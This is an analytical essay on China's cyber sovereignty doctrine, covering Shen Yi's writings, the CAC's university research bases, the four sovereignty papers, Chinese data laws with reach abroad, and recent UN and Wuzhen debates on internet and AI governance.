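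On sovereignty, the ministries repeat Xi's 2015 wording almost exactly. They add that governments have jurisdiction over the infrastructure, resources and activities within their territory, and that no state should use its technological advantage to endanger another's supply chain. Shen had published his main articles on the subject a year earlier.

| Point | The 2017 strategy | Shen in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
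| Legal basis | Sovereign equality under the UN Charter | Sovereign equality, plus the *Tallinn Manual*'s rule on territory |
| What a state controls | Infrastructure, resources and activities on its territory | The same, and explicitly the flow of information |
| Who governs | Governments lead and other parties contribute | States as equals, though he asked whether influence at ICANN should follow technical strength or user numbers |
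| Main forum | The United Nations | No settled choice; he expected India's plan for a UN agency to fail |
| Root zone and root servers | Joint international management of the root servers | The handover of the root zone as an important step, later as a symbolic one |
| Espionage | All hacking is criminal | Intelligence-gathering is a reasonable act of state |

Shen's account and the text agree closely on legal basis and territory, but this is weak evidence that he influenced the text. Shen derived his components of sovereignty from Xi's speeches, and the ministries copied theirs from Xi's Wuzhen speech, so the common source explains the resemblance.

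The strategy is clearer than either Xi or Shen about who should govern. The Chinese text gives governments a "key leading role" (关键主导作用), above all in public policy and security, and gives everyone else a role that matches their position. This is the multilateral model with some of the vocabulary of the multistakeholder model. Companies and civil groups would have much the same position that governments had at ICANN, which Shen had objected to. The strategy has no equivalent of his question about technical strength and user numbers.

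The demand for joint management of the root servers came five months after the IANA transition. Beijing evidently did not think the transition had settled the matter, and neither did Shen.

Shen and the ministries differ most sharply over espionage. The ministries describe China as a victim of hacking and call every form of hacking a crime. Taken literally, that position condemns the NSA's intrusions, the theft of American personnel records and China's own intelligence services. Shen's view that sovereignty is compatible with spying is more candid and better describes how large states behave, but it is harder for a government to put in a diplomatic document.

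Unlike Shen's four components, the strategy includes a section on individuals. It promises to protect citizens' privacy and their right to be informed, to participate, to express themselves and to supervise. The same section treats the free flow of information as compatible with national security and the public interest. Each government would judge the balance under its own laws, so a citizen whose government judged it badly would have no one else to turn to.

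### The base

After co-writing the strategy, the CAC enlisted universities. On 5 July 2018 it and the Education Ministry held a ceremony in Beijing for the first ten research bases on international cyberspace governance. The universities were Tongji, Tsinghua, Fudan, Wuhan, Zhejiang, Beihang, Southeast, the Harbin Institute of Technology, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and the People's Public Security University, which trains police (Tongji University, 2021). The CAC and the ministry wanted the bases to strengthen theory, academic disciplines and specialist training, and to contribute to international exchanges.

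In its 2026 brochure, the Fudan Development Institute (FDDI) lists Fudan's base under the CAC and says it now operates as an established body. The base plans to build a network of officials, companies, universities and researchers, widen international cooperation, and make breakthroughs in strategic research and technology. It hopes to become a trustworthy international think tank. The brochure does not list the base's commissions, budget or reports to government.

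Tongji University, also in Shanghai, has disclosed more about its own base. *Tongji Base for Research on International Governance of Cyberspace* (2021) lists five research priorities, the first being a theoretical system for China's cyber sovereignty and security. The others include a timetable for reforming global governance and a way to put "China-led rules" into effect. The CAC has commissioned major projects from the base, including a study of international strategy and security in cyberspace, and the base regularly sends the CAC newsletters on its work. It has also written papers on assigned topics for the Party's General Office, and says that central leaders commented on them favourably.

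Eight weeks after the ceremony, the head of the CAC's international cooperation bureau brought a delegation of seven to hear Tongji's plans, according to Tongji University's *Director-General Qi Xiaoxia of CAC International Cooperation Bureau visits Tongji* (2021).

All of this evidence is about Tongji, and it shows what the CAC was prepared to ask of a base and how a base could reach senior officials. Fudan's base may well work the same way, since it has the same sponsors and title, but nothing Fudan has published about it confirms that.

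### Whether Shen shapes policy or explains it

The order of events counts against the idea that Shen designed the doctrine. The white paper came out in 2010, and his 2013 essay still set territorial sovereignty aside. He moved towards the government's position years after the government had adopted it.

The evidence that Shen explains policy is much better. After the 2015 summit Xinhua published a guide to Xi's speech, reproduced in Kankanews' *习近平互联网三大要义,你get√到了吗?* ("Xi Jinping's three key points on the internet: have you got them?"). In it Shen said that putting sovereignty first was consistent with China's long-standing opposition to hegemony and interference, and he predicted that the five proposals would profoundly influence global governance. He was still explaining policy in July 2023, when Xi issued new instructions on the internet. A newspaper report of 17 July quoted him as saying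 that Chinese proposals were winning more support abroad. The same day the Fudan Development Institute's *沈逸教授接受CGTN采访谈中国网络空间治理* (2023) ("Professor Shen Yi talks to CGTN about China's cyberspace governance") publicised his comments to the state's international broadcaster on balancing security with development.

Scholars who explain a policy can still influence it when it is unfinished. Creemers cites a 2017 study by Zeng, Stevens and Chen, which found the Chinese-language literature on internet sovereignty fragmented, with substantial disagreement over what the idea meant and how to apply it. They attribute this mainly to the way Chinese policy develops, with leaders often announcing ideas before clearly defining them. Scholars then have to supply the definitions, a need that Shen had recognised. Creemers also cites Shen when describing how China sees itself as disadvantaged by a digital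 divide, so foreign readers learn the Chinese view partly through him.

Shen's institutional position gives him access but limits his independence. The base's sponsor is the regulator whose policies it studies. FDDI describes its mission as advising the Party and the country, and reports close ties with the Party's General Office and policy research office. It also honours Wang Huning as one of the scholars who formed its character in 1993, when he was a Fudan professor. In December 2017 Wang, by then one of the Party's top leaders, opened the Wuzhen summit on Xi's behalf, according to DigiChina's *Wang Huning’s Speech at the 4th World Internet Conference in Wuzhen*. Wang's connection is with the institute, and it does not show that he listens to Shen.

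Shen departs from the official line on espionage, and also by conceding that Washington accepts sovereignty in practice. Both departures make the Chinese case more realistic without challenging the state's authority at home, the subject on which a scholar in his position has the least freedom to disagree. If he has changed any policy, he most likely did so through internal advice, such as his remarks to Xi in 2016 or reports like those Tongji's base writes for the Party, and outsiders cannot read either.

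## From networks to data and AI, 2019 to 2026

In 2016 Shen wrote that China still needed a more precise definition of cyber sovereignty. In October 2019 the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University offered one in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, a short statement of principles. Larger groups of universities and institutes have since revised the statement three times.

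### The sovereignty papers

Version 1.0 keeps the familiar definition of cyber sovereignty as a state's supremacy and independence over the networks on its territory. It derives four rights from this definition: independence in policy, equality in writing international rules, jurisdiction at home, and self-defence within the limits of the UN Charter. Shen's 2016 account included all of these except self-defence. A state seriously harmed by online activity in another country may ask that country for judicial assistance, but version 1.0 goes no further.

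| Version | Fudan's part | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, October 2019 | None | The definition, four rights and five principles |
| 2.0, November 2020 | Co-publisher | Data, four duties, jurisdiction over some conduct abroad |
| 3.0, September 2021 | Co-initiator | Binding legal status, a test for violations, four layers of cyberspace |
| 4.0, November 2023 | Co-initiator | AI, data governance, satellite internet, "long-arm jurisdiction", decoupling, and a survey of seven countries |

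In version 2.0, Wuhan University and its partners gave states duties as well as rights. They said a state should not spy on other countries, enter their critical systems or interfere in their internal affairs. It should not knowingly let anyone use its territory to attack them, and it should protect the lawful rights of its own users. They also went beyond judicial assistance by allowing a state to exercise jurisdiction itself over conduct abroad that has a "genuine and substantial connection" with it, if this is necessary and reasonable. Later in the document they condemned "long-arm jurisdiction", a term Chinese writers mostly use for the application of American law abroad.

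Version 3.0 holds that cyber sovereignty is a binding rule of international law, and that a state breaks it by entering another country's network systems without permission. It concedes that governments disagree about what counts as a violation, but maintains that this does not affect the rule's legal status. This argument is incomplete, because states that disagree about what a rule forbids can all accept it without changing their behavior. The ban on intrusion also conflicts with Shen's view of espionage, as the 2017 strategy did.

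Version 4.0 addresses newer disputes. It warns that satellite internet can bypass national regulators, since a user's dish connects directly to equipment in orbit. It also argues that "decoupling", the effort to cut a country out of supply chains, violates other states' right to decide their own industrial development. By that reasoning, an export ban infringes the buying country's sovereignty, although the selling country is ordinarily exercising its own sovereignty when it decides what to export. The annex lists China's own Export Control Law among the measures that protect the country's cyber sovereignty.

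The papers are more precise than Xi's principles of 2015. If a company in Shanghai holds data about people in Germany, version 4.0 allows Germany to regulate the company's conduct where the connection is close enough, but German authorities would need permission under Chinese law to take the data directly from the company. The papers give no rule for a case in which German law requires the company to erase a record and Chinese law requires it to keep the record. Unlike Shen's 2013 code, version 4.0 does not give a veto to the people whose data is held.

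The papers set much clearer limits on what governments may do to each other than on what a government may do to its own users. States must protect users' "lawful" rights, but each state writes its own laws. States may also restrict information that damages public order, a term the papers do not define. Version 4.0's examples of national practice include Russia's blocking of Western platforms in 2022 and Nigeria's suspension of Twitter from June 2021 to early 2022. Nigeria suspended Twitter after the company deleted a post by the president and locked his account for 12 hours. Version 4.0 criticises neither government's action, so the papers do not add the limit on censorship that was missing from Shen's articles.

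Fudan is named on the papers, but that does not make them Shen's work. Huang Zhixiong of Wuhan University convened the ten-person expert group for version 3.0, and Cai Cuihong was its only member from Fudan. Four of the co-initiators (Fudan, Wuhan, Tsinghua and Beihang) had hosted research bases for the CAC since 2018, but the list of initiators does not include the bases.

### Chinese laws that reach abroad

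China's legislature was considering two data laws when version 2.0 came out, and passed both in 2021. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to organisations abroad that offer goods or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. It would cover a hotel chain in Milan that markets rooms to people in Shanghai. The Data Security Law covers any data activity abroad that harms China's national security, its public interest or the lawful rights of its citizens and organisations.

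Although Shen had described China's doctrine as purely defensive, it also reaches beyond the country's borders. The Chinese justification is that other powers extended their own rules abroad first. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. The American CLOUD Act of the same year lets US authorities demand data from American providers wherever they store it. American secondary sanctions penalise foreigners for dealing with people or companies that Washington has blacklisted.

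Several Chinese provisions do counter such measures directly. Under the Data Security Law, nobody may give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Both laws allow retaliation against countries that discriminate against China. In January 2021 the Commerce Ministry gave itself the power to forbid compliance with foreign sanctions that it considers unjustified. Companies that lose business because someone else obeyed those sanctions can sue in Chinese courts.

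One test of whether a provision is defensive is whether it would still have a use if Washington and Brussels repealed their own laws. The bans on compliance would have little use, so "defensive" describes them fairly. The personal information law would still protect Chinese customers of foreign companies, which is a legitimate purpose, and its reach is about as wide as that of its European model. The Data Security Law's national security clause is harder to call defensive, because it does not depend on any foreign measure or require dealings with anyone in China. It could cover a researcher in Berlin who published data that Beijing considered harmful. The papers' condition of a "genuine and substantial connection" might exclude such a case, but a Chinese authority would decide whether it did.

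Version 4.0 also treats similar laws differently. It describes the EU's regulation, without criticism, as extending European sovereignty through jurisdiction abroad, but calls the frequent use of "long-arm jurisdiction" by unnamed countries a form of hegemony.

### Digital sovereignty in Europe

European politicians began to talk about sovereignty for different reasons. In February 2020 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of regaining "technological sovereignty", meaning a stronger European capacity in AI, data and 5G. A European Parliament paper that July defined digital sovereignty as "Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world", to be achieved through protective mechanisms and "offensive tools" that encourage innovation. Version 3.0 quotes this definition correctly in its English text, but its Chinese text changes the offensive tools to defensive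 ones, perhaps by mistake.

The European idea is mainly about capacity. A country may have full legal authority over foreign cloud companies and still depend on them. The Chinese idea of cyber sovereignty starts with legal authority. The two ideas overlap in data law, and both respond to the dominance of American companies.

*A Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2025), the World Internet Conference's ten-year review, cites Europe's technological sovereignty in a passage describing a growing international consensus behind China's principle. UN expert groups have agreed since 2013 on the narrower point that sovereignty applies to what states do online. The Netherlands and Germany regard it as a binding rule, and France considers unauthorised entry into French systems a possible violation. Those positions concern attacks by other states and include no endorsement of the political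 censorship that China also defends as sovereignty.

### Shen's writing as director

In a July 2020 newspaper article, *安全隐私 治理绩效 AI时代各国如何取舍* ("Security, privacy and governance performance: how countries choose in the AI era"), Shen compared how China and European countries traced the contacts of people with COVID-19. China's health codes drew on centrally accessed records of where mobile phones had been. European systems had phones exchange random numbers with nearby phones over Bluetooth, which avoided a central record of people's movements. Shen thought the Chinese method made government much more effective but posed new risks to privacy, while the European one gave up some effectiveness to protect privacy.

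He offered no measurements of how well either tracing method worked. His main evidence that technology alone does not help was the United States, which had under 5% of the world's people but 26% of confirmed cases and 23% of deaths. Those figures suggest that a country can lead in technology and govern badly, but they provide little evidence about tracing methods, since the United States was not an example of either.

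The article gives individuals more attention than his 2016 work did. Shen asks how to protect sensitive information and keep disease control from intruding deeply into private life. He leaves the answers to sovereign states, which he calls the decisive actors, though the article does not use the term "cyber sovereignty". He does not explain what a citizen could do if the state chose badly. He also rejects "cutting off global cyberspace" and wants data to move quickly between countries, much as he defended interconnection in 2013.

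That autumn the base issued two publications with the Fudan Development Institute and Fudan's China Institute for Cyberspace Strategy. The strategy institute also proposed a workshop on AI and data for the 2020 Internet Governance Forum, a discussion body that governments created at Tunis in 2005. The proposal, *International Governance in Cyberspace* (2020), lists Shen and Cai as speakers from "Civil Society". Academics commonly appear in that category, but Shen directed a base that the CAC had selected and sponsored. His listing illustrates a practical weakness of the multistakeholder model, because a civil society seat does not guarantee that the speaker is independent of government.

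Shen's recent public remarks have moved further from the internet. In the July 2023 interview on security and development that the Fudan Development Institute publicised, he called the digital economy one of the main engines of China's growth. In July 2026 he published an essay on global governance, *以共商共建共享作答时代之问* ("Answering the question of the times through consultation, joint effort and shared benefits"), in the newspaper of China's top political advisory body. Fudan reposted it in August. In it, Shen praises a new government white paper whose first principle is sovereign equality. He mentions AI governance once, in a list with climate change and public health. He does not mention cyber sovereignty, although he signed the essay as director of the base.

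Cyber sovereignty has become less prominent in these writings, though sovereignty in general remains prominent. In 2026 Shen insists that all states, whatever their size or wealth, should take part, decide and benefit equally. He does not return to his 2016 question of how to weight influence at ICANN. He still relies on self-restraint, now expecting major powers to take the lead in treating others as equals. Three pieces are a small sample, and a short essay on world politics is a poor guide to his full views on data or chips, but all three suggest the same pattern.

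### Sovereignty over AI

Version 4.0 warned that misuse of AI could spread false information widely and that incompatible national rules could obstruct trade. It called for broad international participation in common standards, based on respect for sovereignty. These statements do not specify what authority a government has over a model that a company trains in one country, runs in a second and sells to users in a third.

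Other scholars have tried to fill the gap. Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law professor at Beihang, questions whether cyber sovereignty extends to AI, because the concept's content depends on the idea of cyberspace. He proposes a "right of technological autonomy", under which each state would manage its own technological development, choose its partners and take equivalent countermeasures against others. The proposal has the same difficulty as the papers' treatment of decoupling, since one state may consider another's choice of partners an attack on its own development.

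At Fudan, Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) study "sovereign AI", meaning state-led governance of AI that balances industry against security at home and seeks autonomy and influence abroad. They argue from the cases of Brazil and Indonesia that sovereign AI can help developing countries gain technical independence and a stronger voice. They recommend that China support such countries with open-source models that can run locally. Zhang and Chen work at the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which opened in 2025 and is separate from Shen's base. Zhao Houlin, a former head of the ITU, and the American academic Nicholas Dirks co-chair the center's advisory board.

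In *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, Belli (2025) traced how digital sovereignty spread into AI among the BRICS group of emerging economies. Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, presented the paper at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025.

### The UN review of 2025

At the UN in 2025, twenty years after the Tunis summit, governments returned to the older argument about who governs the internet. The General Assembly adopted its review by consensus on 17 December, as the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* records. Governments made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and called multistakeholder cooperation "vital in developing the information society", according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*.

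The negotiators reached that result with difficulty. According to Afnic, the registry for France's .fr domain, a compromise draft met objections a few days before the deadline and the Assembly's president had to intervene. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported complaints from members of the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made decisions that affected them. Shen had made much the same complaint in 2016. Negotiators also disagreed over a separate segment for governments at the forum, and settled on a governmental dialogue in which everyone else may take part.

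Supporters of the multistakeholder model therefore won the wording they wanted and a permanent forum. The forum can only discuss policy, so this changed little about who runs the internet. The review also did not give the UN control of names and addresses, which India had sought for the ITU in 2014. Both sides can still quote the same UN process, and the sovereignty papers cite the 2003 summit's statement that authority over internet public policy is "the sovereign right of States". The next review is due in 2035.

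### Wuzhen in 2026

About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended the Wuzhen summit of 2–5 November 2026, slightly fewer people than in 2015 but from more places, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries met to discuss AI, and the organisers gave awards to IBM and AMD as well as to Chinese companies. The World Internet Conference (2026) named two UN bodies, the Department of Economic and Social Affairs and the World Intellectual Property Organization, among the summit's supporters. Their support gives the summit standing but does not commit them to China's view of sovereignty.

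The summit's theme was open source. Organisers published an 18-proposal initiative on open AI and a report on the risks of the most advanced systems. Engineers from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download, argued that openness lets more people help build AI but also raises safety questions. Neither the *People's Daily* nor the Xinhua round-up of the summit contains the phrase "cyber sovereignty", although Xi had made it his first principle there in 2015.

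Beijing has not dropped the principle. A year earlier, the World Internet Conference still called it "fundamental" and put sovereign equality first among its goals for the next phase. The CAC also remains closely involved in the summit. Guangming Online (2026) reported that the CAC co-hosted a forum on cyberspace cooperation, where one of its deputy directors spoke alongside officials from Cape Verde and Tajikistan.

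Open models may serve the same purpose with less controversy. A government that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers no longer needs an American company's permission to use it, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. The government still needs chips, and it has no say in how the Chinese company trains the next version.
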